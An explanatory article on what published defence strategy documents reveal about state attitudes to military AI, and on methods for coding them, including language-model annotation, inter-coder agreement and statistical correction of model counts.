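# What official defence strategy documents reveal about state attitudes to AI control and risk

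## What defence strategy documents are and who writes them

Defence strategy documents are public texts in which governments set out their security or defence aims. Well over a hundred countries have published at least one. In the past decade some governments have added texts on how their armed forces will use artificial intelligence, and many of these cover who decides to use force, testing, and how to keep a crisis from getting worse. Researchers and diplomats read them for signs of how seriously a state takes the risks of military AI. How reliable those signs are depends a good deal on the kind of text, who wrote it and for whom.

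### Kinds of text and their authority

Official texts on defence and military AI fall into a few types, which differ in who issues them, who they are meant for and, above all, whether they are binding.

| Kind | Who issues it | Main readers | Force | Level of detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National security strategy | President's or prime minister's office | The whole government, the legislature, other states | States aims; orders nobody directly | Broad |
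| Defence white paper | Defence ministry or cabinet | Parliament, allies, industry | States plans that still need budgets | Threats, forces, spending |
| Defence AI strategy | Defence ministry | Ministry staff, suppliers, allies | Mostly aims, sometimes with tasks | Priorities and responsible offices |
| Directive | Minister or senior officials | Ministry staff and armed forces | Binds them as an internal order | Procedures, approvals, named posts |
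| Doctrine | Doctrine centres of the armed forces | Commanders and troops | Official guidance that leaves room for judgement | How to plan and fight |
| Diplomatic position paper | Foreign ministry, often with the defence ministry | Other states, UN bodies | Usually no legal force | Short; principles and proposals |

The White House's *2025 National Security Strategy* (2025) is a recent example of the broadest kind of defence strategy document. It is organised around what the United States should want, what means it has, and how to connect the two. China's 2019 defence white paper is more specific. According to Vestner's *From Strategy to Orders* (2023), its goals include the modernisation and "informatization" of the Chinese armed forces, with AI as one part of the programme.

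Britain's defence AI strategy describes how the Ministry of Defence organises its work on AI, while its later directive sets rules for that work. Under the ministry's Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy (2022), no single part of the ministry owns AI. Head office sets policy and directs the main programmes, and each business unit pursues the forms of AI most relevant to its work. The directive, *JSP 936 Part 1* (2024), belongs to the ministry's series of internal rules, the Joint Service Publications. The ministry calls it the principal policy framework for adopting AI safely and responsibly, but it does not list compliant systems, so an outsider cannot tell from the text which projects would pass.

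A defence document's title can be a poor guide to its contents, because a text called a strategy may give orders as well as state aims. In January 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, whose post the Trump administration has renamed Secretary of War, issued an "Artificial Intelligence Strategy" as a memorandum to senior Pentagon leaders and commanders (Department of War, 2026). According to Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026), the six-page memorandum sets up seven "pace-setting projects" and directs the department's components to make their data centrally available for AI training and analysis.

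Doctrine sets out how soldiers fight and how commanders make decisions. Richard Creed, who directs the US Army office that writes it, calls it a "foundational language", as quoted by the military news site Task & Purpose. The army now gives soldiers new drones, for example, and revises its doctrine from what they learn, instead of going through a process that took years, according to the U.S. Army's *Army adapts doctrine force-wide, integrating drone lessons to achieve 'drone dominance'*. Scholars also use the word more loosely, as when Gannon's *Military Doctrines Dataset* applies it to 819 national security strategy documents. In Vestner's scheme, plans, rules of engagement and orders rank below doctrine, and armed forces seldom publish them.

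Britain's contribution to the UN Secretary-General's report on military AI is a diplomatic document. Uma Kumaran cited it when answering a question for the Foreign Office in October 2026, along with Britain's co-sponsorship of the UN resolution that preceded the report (UK Parliament, *Armed Conflict*, 2026). The Ministry of Defence wrote JSP 936, so comparing its wording with Kumaran's answer means comparing the work of different officials.

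### How the texts became public

States long kept most of their defence strategy secret. Stolberg (2012), in *How Nation-States Craft National Security Strategy Documents*, notes that democracies either classified their strategies or scattered the unclassified parts across speeches, testimony and press conferences. The Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986, which reorganised the American armed forces, requires the president to issue a national security strategy every year, but presidents have generally published about one a term. The White House published the first public one in 1987. In Britain at the time, members of Parliament could not even mention "national security" in the chamber, according to Andrew Neal, a professor of international security at the University of Edinburgh.

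Governments published defence papers before 1987. Gannon's country list, *Military Doctrines*, includes an Australian defence white paper from 1976, so 1987 marks the start of only one genre. *Security and defence policy documents* (Briones Razeto and Jenne, 2021) reports that publication became common international practice in the 1990s. The University of Edinburgh's *The National Security and Defence Documents Dataset*, which Neal created, now holds 607 documents from 119 countries for the years 1987 to 2024. The 119 includes countries with only one document, sometimes an old one, so fewer must publish regularly. Gannon's list likewise includes Aruba for a single plan from 2008. Neal, Wilson and Gardner (2022) found in *National security strategies, emergent powers and 'sustaining peace'* that poorer and less free countries publish less.

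Texts on military AI are rarer still. Vestner put the number of national AI strategies at around 50 and observed that most barely mention defence. As of January 2023, Russia had published no policy on military AI.

### Drafting, clearance and audiences

The American process is the best documented. In theory, the president's strategy guides the defence secretary's National Defense Strategy, which guides a National Military Strategy from the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The army, navy and air force then write their own strategies, which lead to operating concepts and eventually doctrine. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Waiting for the Documents* (2022) describes a messier process in practice. White House staff compete over who gets to write in the president's voice. When the draft goes round the departments, each one tries to insert or defend language that protects its programmes,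 fearing that anything left out will be easier to cut from the budget. Drafters settle some of these disputes by weakening or deleting a phrase. They leave others unsettled, so the same country may appear as a partner in one chapter and a competitor in another. The term "strategic partnership" itself came into use partly to avoid binding alliance commitments.

Don Snider, who prepared the 1988 strategy as an army colonel on the National Security Council staff, describes strategy emerging "after protracted bargaining and compromise" in *The National Security Strategy* (1995). A vague sentence on human control may therefore have begun as a firm one that some department would not accept. It may equally have been absent from the first draft. Readers cannot tell which from the published wording.

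Who takes part in drafting varies by country. Stolberg interviewed officials who had worked on such texts in Australia, Brazil, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Australia included budget managers at every step of drafting and formally consulted civil society on the 2009 white paper. In South Africa the legislature guided the work in detail. In Britain, an ethics panel with members from defence, academia, industry and civil society advised on the 2022 AI strategy and reviewed draft policy, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025). Some of the ethical concern in a British text may therefore have come from outside the ministry, with officials accepting it.

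Governments also write these texts for several audiences. In *Looking Back at the 1988 National Security Strategy*, a podcast page from the US Army War College's War Room, Snider named the administration itself, Congress, the political parties, allies and adversaries. He called the result "a political document of the first order", one that helps an administration build consensus within its own ranks. Companies also read the documents to learn what the ministry will buy. A line such as "people will remain responsible for the use of force" can reassure members of parliament and allied governments, while a supplier can take it to mean that its software needs an approval step, and staff that somebody will have to document that step. A rival's analysts may read the same line as a sign of restraint, or as a promise that would be abandoned soon after a war began. The drafters know about all these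 readers and tend to choose words that none of them will strongly object to.

### The terms that matter

An autonomous weapon system selects and engages targets without further human intervention once someone activates it. A decision-support system sorts sensor data, flags possible targets or proposes courses of action, and a person then decides. The British Army is buying decision-support tools for its ASGARD programme, for which 26 suppliers hold contracts under a £900 million framework, according to *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* from CSIS, a Washington think tank. The two categories are clearly distinct on paper, but in use the difference depends on what the person does. An officer who approves a suggested target every few seconds formally makes each decision but has little chance to disagree.

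Officials often describe a person's role in terms of a "loop", the cycle from finding a target to attacking it. With a human *in* the loop, the system cannot attack until a person approves. A human *on* the loop watches a system that can attack by itself and can stop it if there is time to step in. Human control is the broader requirement that people decide on or supervise the use of force, and states word it in many ways.

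Safety testing means checking, before and during use, that a system works as intended and fails safely. Official texts more often call this "test and evaluation" or "verification and validation". Engineers verify a system by checking it against its specification, and validate it by checking that it does its job in the conditions where people will use it. An image recogniser could meet its specification but fail validation because it performs poorly in fog, where the forces that need it operate.

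Escalation is a crisis or conflict becoming more violent or wider, whether by intent or by accident. Much of the worry about AI's effect on escalation is about speed. Vestner describes the concern that fighting could become too fast for people to follow, so that they lose control of events and a conflict escalates without anyone choosing it.

### What a state says, what its officials believe, what it does

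If a ministry publishes a promise to keep a human in the loop, that is direct evidence only that the state has publicly committed itself. Further evidence is needed to show that its officials care about human control or that its forces keep the promise.

Neal points out that many countries have classified versions of these documents, and that outsiders cannot know what security officials really think without seeing inside. Some versions are eventually declassified, and Marina Henke describes finding such strategies in archives in a conversation in the Texas National Security Review's *The Art and Science of Grand Strategy* (2025). Occasionally one leaks sooner. Shortly after the White House published its 2025 strategy, Defense One's *‘Make Europe Great Again’ and more from a longer version* (2025) described an unpublished draft with the same main points and additional proposals, including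 new ways for the United States to lead abroad. The White House denied that such a version existed.

A state's conduct shows up in its budgets, contracts, tests and operations. The Foreign Policy Research Institute explains that Pentagon officials can formally validate the need for a capability and still never buy it, because budgeting is a separate process. *Understanding National Security Strategies Through Time* (2023) acknowledges that presidents may ignore their own strategies. Britain offers a small example of a rule followed by action. Its defence ministry reports that after JSP 936 was published, every component of the ministry nominated a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who answers for the safe and ethical use of AI there. This doesn't show whether those officers have ever stopped a project. Political scientists have studied whether declaratory policy, meaning what a state publicly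 says it will or will not do, predicts its behaviour.

### When a machine drafts the text

Thomas reported, based on a Freedom of Information request, that the UK Ministry of Defence does not centrally track where its staff use AI in policy documents and leaves individuals to verify what the tools produce (*UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*, 13 November 2026).

The ministry had been using such tools for some time. UK Defence Journal's *Britain using AI to strengthen forces through greater mass* reports that Maria Eagle, then a defence minister, told Parliament the ministry was trialling generative AI to "accelerate policy work". Officials also used AI to help analyse more than 8,000 responses, totalling about 2.2 million words, for the 2025 Strategic Defence Review. But Army Technology's *UK MoD using AI to help prepare defence review outcome* quotes a minister as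 saying that the three named reviewers alone made the drafting decisions.

Britain is not the only country whose defence staff have AI tools. The New Zealand Ministry of Defence, the civilian agency that develops the country's defence policy, has approved Microsoft's Copilot Chat for its staff. The Pentagon offers its personnel a version of ChatGPT for work that includes planning and policy, according to the Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*. Rogelberg (2026), in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off*, reports that the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, described using AI to cut the staff time needed to draft a report to Congress from 200 hours to five.

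The US Army's doctrine writers have been cautious in using AI. *Army doctrine writers embrace AI to speed knowledge to the force* (Stenson, 2026) describes one case in which an author kept a single sentence of the three paragraphs a tool produced. In another, a tool based a test question on an outdated manual, and the user caught the mistake only because they were an expert on the subject. Creed requires humans to review every line.

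It is hard to know how much official prose language models now write. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, estimated that language models had generated or modified nearly 14 per cent of the text in UN press releases by late 2024, up from about 3 per cent in early 2023. The 3 per cent figure is close to the false positive rate they found in company press releases from before ChatGPT. Their method estimates a share across thousands of texts, so it would not show whether a model wrote a particular paragraph of a defence strategy.

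Analysts who infer intent from wording assume that somebody chose the words. Bargaining between departments gives that assumption some support, because if officials fought over a phrase and it survived, at least one of them wanted it. The inference is weaker when officials draft with a language model. A model asked for a paragraph on military AI tends to produce phrases common in its training texts, such as "meaningful human control" or "rigorous testing", and a busy official may leave them in. Mentions of human control could then rise across many countries without any official having become more worried. Two ministries that use the same model could look as if one had copied the other, and a new phrase in a later edition might only reflect a change of software.

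Machine drafting does little harm to these documents as a record of what a state says. Ministers have rarely written their own strategies, and a text that a government publishes in its own name commits it regardless of where the first draft came from, so parliament and allies can still hold it to the words. Machine drafting does more harm to conclusions about what a state believes, especially those that rest on word counts or small shifts in phrasing. Passages that name an office, a deadline or an approval step are probably the least affected, because someone in the ministry has to agree to do the work. For the rest of a British policy paper, a researcher who wants to know whether a person chose a given phrase would have to find the official who drafted it and ask.

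## How strategy texts are turned into measurements

Researchers measure strategy documents by content analysis, which means sorting passages into categories under written rules, then counting or scoring the results. The result might be a table scoring one country 3 out of 4 on human control and 1 out of 4 on escalation. Nobody appears to have published a study that codes human control, safety testing and escalation together across many countries' defence texts. But researchers have used the same methods on civilian AI rules, company reports, party manifestos and news of political violence, and their work shows how to run such a study and where it tends to go wrong.

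### Choosing the texts

A researcher first decides which texts belong in the corpus, and should do so before reading them for content. If the researcher instead codes whatever a search for "responsible military AI" returns, every country in the corpus will show concern, because the search leaves out countries that express none.

Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, used a stricter procedure to collect civilian rules. They began with the OECD and UNESCO inventories, then searched official gazettes, statute databases and the websites of ministries and regulators, using the same search terms for every country. They accepted no summaries or press reports as sources. A search ended only when the researcher had checked every type of source and an outside expert had found no further texts. They collected 101 laws,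 guidelines, strategies and bills.

Defence was deliberately left out of the count because armed forces often work under unpublished rules. An outsider cannot tell an unpublished rule from one that does not exist, so any defence count would have gaps of unknown size. Anyone who studies defence strategy has to accept those gaps and limit their claims to what governments have published.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, looked for statements about AI risk from 200 of the world's largest companies. To choose search phrases, they collected relevant documents from ten companies by hand, then checked how many of these each phrase found and how many irrelevant results it returned. They accepted more irrelevant results to avoid missing relevant documents, then cut 13,999 search results down to 539 documents. They also added every company's latest annual report, regardless of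 what the search had found, so companies that said nothing about AI stayed in the study and were counted as saying nothing.

The equivalent for defence would be every country's latest white paper or national security strategy, plus any text on military AI. The researcher should record each document's type and date. A country that publishes its directives will look stricter than one that publishes only strategies, even if their ministries follow identical internal rules. A white paper from 2008 will probably have no passage on testing AI, but that is weak evidence of the government's view today.

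### Translating and splitting

Translation can change how a passage is coded. The French *contrôle* often means checking or inspection, while the English "control" suggests command. The Chinese *anquan* covers both safety and security, so a sentence about *anquan* testing may concern accidents, hackers or both. Schwab and colleagues kept each passage in the original as well as in English. For Arabic, German, Hebrew and Korean, which nobody on the team read well enough, they translated with AI, translated the result back to compare it with the original, and asked experts to settle the differences. A ministry's own English version is the right text for studying what it tells foreign governments, but the original is better for studying what it tells its own officers.

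The next decision is how much text gets one code. Coding each sentence separately makes counting easy but can separate a rule from its exception. An invented strategy might say, "An officer must approve every attack. This does not apply to defence against incoming missiles." The first sentence would be coded as a strict rule, and the second as a remark about missiles. Schwab and colleagues made one record per section, and warn that the number of records reflects how dense the drafting is rather than how strong the duties are. Saeri and colleagues cut a window of up to 2,000 characters around each of 165 search terms and merged nearby windows, which gave 7,085 passages. Their method takes little work but misses passages that contain no search term. For example, a search for "human control", "oversight" and "AI" would miss "No weapon will fire unless an officer has ordered it." A sensible compromise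 for strategy documents is to code sentences while showing the coder the whole section.

### Writing the coding scheme

A coding scheme, or codebook, has to define each category precisely enough that a stranger could apply it. Halterman and Keith (2024), in *Codebook LLMs*, recommend that every entry include a label, a one-sentence definition, clarifications of what belongs and what does not, and examples of both. They illustrate the need for this detail with the word "protest". One American dataset counts rallies in support of a person as protests, while a widely used scheme for coding political events excludes them. Both choices are reasonable, but a coder who relies on the everyday meaning will get one of them wrong.

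The codebook entry for human control might cover any passage on who must decide on or supervise the use of force, including attacks that a decision-support system suggests. It would exclude "human-centred AI" in a paragraph on payroll software. Since states disagree about what adequate control requires, the coder records the wording without judging whether it is enough. An entry for safety testing needs to include "test and evaluation" and "verification and validation" as well as "safety", but exclude trials that only measure a missile's range. Escalation is the hardest of the three to code because a ministry may write that it fears escalation, that it will threaten escalation to deter an enemy, or that costs are escalating. Only the fear counts as concern. Threats need a separate code, because a researcher who combines them with fears will score a belligerent text as cautious.

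### A scale of commitment strength

How firmly a ministry commits to human control matters more than whether it mentions the subject. The scale below is an illustration, not an established instrument, and its example sentences are invented.

| Level | Human control | Safety testing | Escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 Silent | No relevant passage | No relevant passage | No relevant passage |
| 1 Mention | "AI raises questions about the human role in war." | "Testing AI is difficult for all armed forces." | "AI may make crises move faster." |
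| 2 Aim | "We seek to keep people responsible for the use of force." | "We aim to field AI that is reliable and well tested." | "We will work to reduce the risk of accidental conflict." |
| 3 Rule | "An officer must approve each attack." | "No AI system may enter service before it passes safety tests." | "No automated system may return fire across a border." |
| 4 Rule with a responsible office and a check | "An officer must approve each attack, and the inspector general audits the records yearly." | "The head of testing certifies each system and reports failures to parliament." | "The operations centre authorises any return fire across a border, and a yearly exercise tests the procedure." |

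The levels are in order, but the gaps between them are not equal, so an average of 2.5 has no clear meaning. Reporting how many countries reach level 3 or above is safer.

The length of a passage doesn't show how strong a commitment it makes. A project at the MIT AI Risk Initiative rated more than 1,000 AI governance documents from 1 to 3 by how extensively each covered a given risk, and *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) builds on its ratings. Good coverage in that project requires clear, specific references and several sentences of description. Three paragraphs expressing concern about the human role in war would count as good coverage but reach only level 1 or 2 on the strength scale, while one clause that forbids firing without an officer's order would count as minimal coverage but reach level 3. Schwab and colleagues found that detail and strength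 can also diverge in practice. Nearly half of the non-binding texts in their corpus defined general-purpose AI, but only five of the 20 binding ones did.

The scale grades wording, so the document's authority needs a separate column, because "must" is an order in a directive but may be only emphasis in a strategy.

The coding sheet also needs columns for what a rule covers, what it exempts, who can waive it, and whether that person has to leave a record. Suppose a directive requires an officer to approve every attack by an autonomous weapon system, exempts the defence of ships and bases, and lets the minister waive the rule in urgent military need. If it also names a responsible office and requires an audit, it scores 4. But it does not cover decision-support software, it exempts the situations that leave a person the least time to think, and it can be waived in the war where the rule would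 matter most. Without the extra columns, this directive would be coded the same as an absolute rule.

Researchers then have to combine the codes for passages into a score for each country. Schwab and colleagues used the most forceful text in each area, and note that one provision can produce the same entry in their table as twenty. Taking the highest score lets a single strict sentence in a forgotten text determine a country's score. Averaging lowers the scores of long documents, because each passing mention brings the average down. Reporting the highest level together with the number of passages and the date avoids most of these problems. Adding up the scores for the three concerns is not useful, because a 4 on testing does not make up for a 0 on escalation.

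### Who or what does the coding

Counting how often a term appears is the oldest shortcut. Suppose country A mentions human control 12 times in a white paper of 60,000 words, and country B mentions it 4 times in an AI strategy of 5,000 words. A has three times as many mentions, but per 10,000 words A has 12 ÷ 60,000 × 10,000 = 2 and B has 4 ÷ 5,000 × 10,000 = 8, so B looks four times as concerned. This rate corrects for the length of a document but not for how much of it is about AI. If only 3,000 words of A's white paper deal with AI and contain all 12 mentions, A's rate within that part is 40 per 10,000 words. Rates based on small counts are also unstable, since one more mention would move B from 8 to 10.

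Topic models need no word list. The classic version, latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), treats each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a set of words with probabilities. The algorithm infers the topics from words that tend to occur together, and the researcher chooses the number of topics and names them. It ignores word order, so it treats "people control machines" and "machines control people" as identical. Söderwall and Telešova (2025), in *A Comparative Study with LDA and BERTopic*, ran LDA and the newer BERTopic on AI policies from the OECD's collection. LDA did better on statistical measures, but people found BERTopic's topics easier to understand. Topic models are useful for finding the AI chapters in a long white paper, but they cannot distinguish an aim from a rule.

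A trained classifier learns from passages that people have already coded. Halterman and Keith trained a small language model on about 21,000 hand-coded news reports of violence in Pakistan. Training raised its F1 score, which combines the share of its labels that are right with the share of true cases it finds, from 0.53 to 0.82, where 1 is perfect. On party manifestos, with 142 categories and about 8,000 training examples, the score reached only 0.38 after training. A defence study would be closer to the manifestos, because there may be only a few dozen level 4 passages in the world, most of them from a handful of ministries that publish a lot. A classifier would learn those ministries' wording.

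Textual-entailment models predict whether a passage supports a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. The researcher writes the hypotheses, such as "a person must approve each attack". *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on news of political events, where the code depends on whether an act was announced, carried out or ended. Announcing a hunger strike is coded as a threat, staging one as a protest and ending one as yielding. A system with hand-written hypotheses and a decision tree had an F1 score of 0.82. Four small language models with the fullest codebook averaged 0.63, and a dictionary-based program scored much lower still. Strategy documents call for the same distinctions, since a state can use similar wording to say that it "will establish", "has established" or "no longer requires" a testing office.

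A large language model can read the whole codebook and a passage and return a code, ideally quoting the words that justify it. *Leveraging Language Models for Interpretable Analysis of Narratives in a Large Corpus* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses a topic model to select documents, then has a language model answer a fixed list of multiple-choice questions about each one. The method can also return the passages behind each answer so a person can check it.

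The usual sources of error affect these methods differently:

| Method | Negation | Euphemism | Boilerplate | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word count | Counts a refusal as a mention | Misses any phrase not on the list | Counts every copy | Needs a new list for each language |
| Topic model | Loses the "not" with the word order | May group a euphemism with plainer terms | Can turn copied text into a topic | Tends to sort texts by translator |
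| Trained classifier | Copes if its examples include refusals | Recognises what its examples contain | Can take stock phrases as a shortcut | Weakens in unfamiliar languages |
| Textual entailment | Can return "contradicts" | Depends on how the researcher words the hypothesis | Gives a stock phrase full credit | Varies with the languages in its training |
| Large language model | Usually copes, less surely with distant exceptions | Often decodes it, sometimes wrongly | Gives credit unless the codebook forbids it | Reads many languages but may smooth over ambiguity |

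A euphemism such as "engage targets at machine speed" may mean that no person approves the attack, even though it contains neither "autonomous" nor "human".

### How well language models code political texts

Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) make the most direct comparison of human and model coding in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*. They drew 100 texts from each of 14 published political-science studies and gave the same codebooks to 13 language models and three doctoral students. On the seven easier tasks, the students' chance-corrected agreement with one another averaged 0.61, and every model except the oldest agreed with them at between 0.47 and 0.64. On the seven harder tasks, the students' agreement averaged 0.28, and those same models agreed with them at between 0.29 and 0.44. People and models also had trouble with the same texts. The students had no training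 or discussion, so a practised team would probably agree with one another more. Saeri and colleagues found much the same in company documents, where their model agreed with human coders better than the coders agreed with each other, though they still had a person review every final classification.

Agreement does not prove that a model follows the codebook. A study by He and colleagues reversed the order of the entries, which should make no difference, but 21.2 per cent of the predictions changed. Halterman and Keith swapped the labels so that each had another category's definition, and the models did worse, which suggests that they relied on the label's familiar meaning. In one case a model chose "rally" because the word occurred in the text, although the text matched the definition of a different category. Both teams used small models that are far less capable than today's best. But size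 alone does not remove the risk, because "human control" has a strong everyday meaning that a study's definition may deliberately narrow.

Scoring a document seems harder than identifying its topic. In *Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives* (2026), a model scored policy documents on a 5-point scale, and its scores differed from the experts' by one to two points on average, although the experts agreed closely with each other. The paper's suggested explanation is that the model lacked worked examples and a detailed scoring guide. On the strength scale above, a one-point error is enough to record an aim as a rule.

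### Checking whether coders agree

Two people code the same 100 sentences for human control. Both say yes to 20 and both say no to 65. The first coder alone says yes to 10, and the second alone to 5. They agree on 85 of the 100 sentences, so their agreement rate is 0.85.

Some of that is luck. The first coder says yes to 30 sentences in all and the second to 25. If each scattered those answers at random, both would say yes with probability 0.30 × 0.25 = 0.075 and both would say no with probability 0.70 × 0.75 = 0.525, so chance alone would give an agreement of 0.60. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance the coders covered:

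kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.85 − 0.60) ÷ (1 − 0.60) = 0.625

A score of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. A related measure, Krippendorff's alpha, is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with more than two coders, and on an ordered scale it can count a split between 3 and 4 as a smaller disagreement than one between 0 and 4.

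The correction for chance matters most when a category is rare, as strict rules on escalation are likely to be. In four of the studies that Nakamura and colleagues repeated, coders gave a positive code to fewer than 14 per cent of texts. Plain agreement was above 85 per cent in all four, yet alpha stayed below 0.45, because coders who rarely give a positive code will agree most of the time by chance.

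When coders disagree, it is worth finding out why before blaming them. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (Tai and Li, 2026) describes a codebook for identifying politicians who claim credit for the results of EU summits. Its original coders reached an alpha of 0.78 after several rounds of training, while independent coders who had only the published codebook reached about 0.43. The first team had evidently relied on a shared understanding of the scheme that the codebook did not fully record.

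Tai and Li propose auditing the categories with the most errors. The researcher reads five to ten of the affected passages and decides among four explanations: the model failed to apply a clear rule, the codebook is unclear, the human code is wrong, or the case requires a decision about the concept that nobody has made yet. The researcher rewrites the codebook only if it is unclear, then tests the new version on texts not used in the audit. Rewriting reduced the targeted errors in both codebooks Tai and Li tried. Nakamura and colleagues also rewrote an unclear codebook, and agreement among their students rose from 0.27 to 0.64, although two of the weaker models did worse with the longer instructions.

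Coders of defence texts would disagree about a sentence like "People will remain at the centre of our use of AI". It might be an aim about the use of force, or only a polite remark about staff. The codebook should include a rule for such cases before coding begins, for instance that a sentence counts as an aim about the use of force only if it refers to weapons, targets or attacks.

High agreement does not prove that a reading is correct. Two coders who share a misunderstanding will agree, and a model run twice on the same settings will usually repeat its mistakes.

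### Correcting a model's count

Suppose a model codes 1,000 sentences and marks 300 of them, or 30 per cent, as human control. The researcher draws 100 of the sentences at random and has people code them. The model marks 30 of these as human control and people mark 24, so the model overcounts by 6 percentage points in the sample. Subtracting those 6 points from the model's 30 per cent for all 1,000 sentences gives a corrected estimate of 24 per cent.

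The corrected estimate, 24 per cent, equals the human figure for the sample because the model marked 30 per cent of passages in both the sample and the whole set. If the model had marked 33 of the 100 sampled passages, it would have overcounted by 9, and the corrected estimate would be 21 per cent. The estimate would be lower because the sample would contain slightly more passages likely to qualify than the whole set does.

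The general method is by Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, who call it design-based supervised learning. It gives every sentence a corrected label:

corrected label = model's label + (R ÷ π) × (human code − model's label)

R is 1 if people coded the sentence and 0 otherwise. π is the probability that the researcher would pick that sentence for hand-coding, here 100 ÷ 1,000 = 0.1. For the 900 sentences outside the sample, the second term is zero, so the model's label is unchanged. Inside the sample, each correction is multiplied by ten because each sentence represents ten. The total is 300 + 10 × (24 − 30) = 240, or 24 per cent of the 1,000 sentences. Only sums and averages of the corrected labels are meaningful. A single sentence that the model marked and people rejected, for example, gets 1 + 10 × (0 − 1) = −9.

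The correction works however bad the model is. Averaged over all the samples the researcher might have drawn, the weighted corrections equal the model's total error. This holds only if the researcher knows each sentence's probability of selection and that probability is never zero, so coding only the first 100 pages, or only the countries with good English translations, would not work.

A better language model makes the estimate more precise. If the model and the human coders disagreed on ten sentences in the sample, eight marked only by the model and two marked only by people, the 95 per cent interval would be roughly 18 to 30 per cent, compared with 16 to 32 per cent from the hand codes alone. In their full method, Egami and colleagues first train a separate statistical model to predict the human code from the language model's label and other facts about the text. They then use the corrected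 labels in a regression, for example to test whether democracies write more about testing.

Even a fairly accurate model can give misleading results. In a simulation where 90 per cent of the labels were correct, intervals that should have contained the true value 95 per cent of the time did so only 40 per cent of the time, because the mistakes did not cancel out. In a defence corpus, a model that mistakes polished stock phrases for rules would inflate the scores of the ministries that write the most polished prose. If those ministries are mostly in wealthy democracies, the error would look like a finding about those countries.

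Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, repeated 37 coding tasks from 21 published studies with 18 models and tested 2,361 hypotheses on the results. Even the strongest models led to a wrong conclusion for about 31 per cent of the hypotheses. By picking a convenient model and prompt, a researcher could have produced a false positive for 94 per cent of the hypotheses in which there was no real effect. Using only 100 human codes kept false positives to about 10 per cent. Corrections such as Egami and colleagues' also reduced false positives, but they missed up to 60 percentage points more of the real effects. A study of about a hundred countries has little data, so it may detect only large differences. Researchers should also fix the model, prompt and codebook before anyone sees the results.

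Baumann and colleagues treat the human codes as the truth, as the correction does. Nakamura and colleagues object that some texts have no single right code, and that human judgements about them have no special authority. They propose reporting a range instead. If 200 of 1,000 sentences clearly concern human control and another 80 could be coded either way, the share lies between 20 and 28 per cent. The 80 are most likely to be sentences on which several models disagree. The objection has some force for strategy documents, because drafters choose vague words on purpose, and forcing a vague sentence into one category removes the ambiguity they intended.

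Neither approach corrects the score of a single country. If the 1,000 sentences come from 40 countries, a random 100 includes about two or three from each, which is enough to correct the overall share but too few to correct Norway's. The researcher has to sample within each country, or have people check every passage that the model puts at level 3 or 4.

### What the scores measure

Reliability means that coders agree, and validity means that the measure captures what it is meant to capture. Researchers usually argue for validity using several kinds of evidence.

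A measure has content validity if it covers all of the concept and nothing else. A measure of human control that covers weapons but ignores the software that suggests targets is incomplete. Researchers usually check this by giving the codebook to people who know the field, here military lawyers, test engineers and officers, and asking what is missing.

Convergent validity means that the measure agrees with other measures of the same thing, such as expert ratings or an existing index like Gannon's. Agreement with experts is weak evidence if they formed their views by reading the same white papers. Saeri and colleagues compared companies' statements with the judgements of 272 AI risk experts. Companies in sectors that the experts thought more vulnerable to a risk were more likely to acknowledge it, as one would hope. Companies with the most responsibility for dealing with a risk were no more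 likely to acknowledge it than others. Those companies may neglect their duties, or public statements may be a poor gauge of what companies recognise, and the comparison cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Scores have predictive validity if they forecast later events. If scores for safety testing are valid in this sense, ministries with high scores should later delay or cancel more systems that fail their tests. When the forecast fails, either the coding was poor or the governments did not keep their word. A researcher who has already checked content and convergent validity has more reason to suspect the governments.

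Silence is the hardest code to interpret. A ministry may say nothing about escalation because it has not considered the subject, covers it in a classified order, or could not get departments to agree on wording, or because the document was only about procurement. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), a study of the Canadian government's public register of 409 AI systems, treats the register as a record of how departments choose to document and present their AI, not as an audit of the systems. Likewise, a topic's absence from a white paper does not show that the ministry has no position on it.

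Schwab and colleagues used two codes for missing evidence. They recorded a "confirmed absence" only after a completed search had found nothing, and "coverage uncertain" where they could not finish the search or were not satisfied with it. Suppose a defence study of 100 countries finds a published rule on human control in 30, confirms its absence in 45, and cannot obtain the relevant texts for the other 25. The study could report that 40 per cent of the 75 countries whose texts it could read have a published rule, and that the figure for all 100 lies between 30 and 55 per cent. Coding the 25 as zeros would give 30 per cent and hide the uncertainty. Some of the 45 may also have a secret rule, which no coding scheme could detect.

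## What large collections of national security documents show

Several research teams have used computers to analyse hundreds of national security documents at once. They have measured which threats governments name, how much space climate change gets, and how warmly one state writes about another. Anyone using the same methods to study how governments write about human control, testing or escalation would probably start from the same collections, and the results would have the same gaps.

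### The Edinburgh and OECD collections

Neal and Gardner released the *National Security and Defence Documents Dataset (1987-2024)* with 575 documents from 113 countries, and it later grew to the 607 documents from 119 countries mentioned earlier. Neal (2024) explains on the Rethinking Security blog that he and his student assistants worked through the standard ISO list of 249 countries and dependent territories, searching in many languages, including Georgian. Each text comes in its original language, with a machine translation where needed and around 50 variables on the document and its country, such as regime type, alliance membership and national income. The project cost less than £10,000.

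Neal's *Leaders' preambles and world ordering in national security strategy documents* (Duck of Minerva, 2024) gives the collection's total as over 600 documents from 126 countries, which is more countries than either public version contains. The compilers may have narrowed their definition of a top-level document before release. A reported share of "all countries that publish" is therefore clear only if the version is named.

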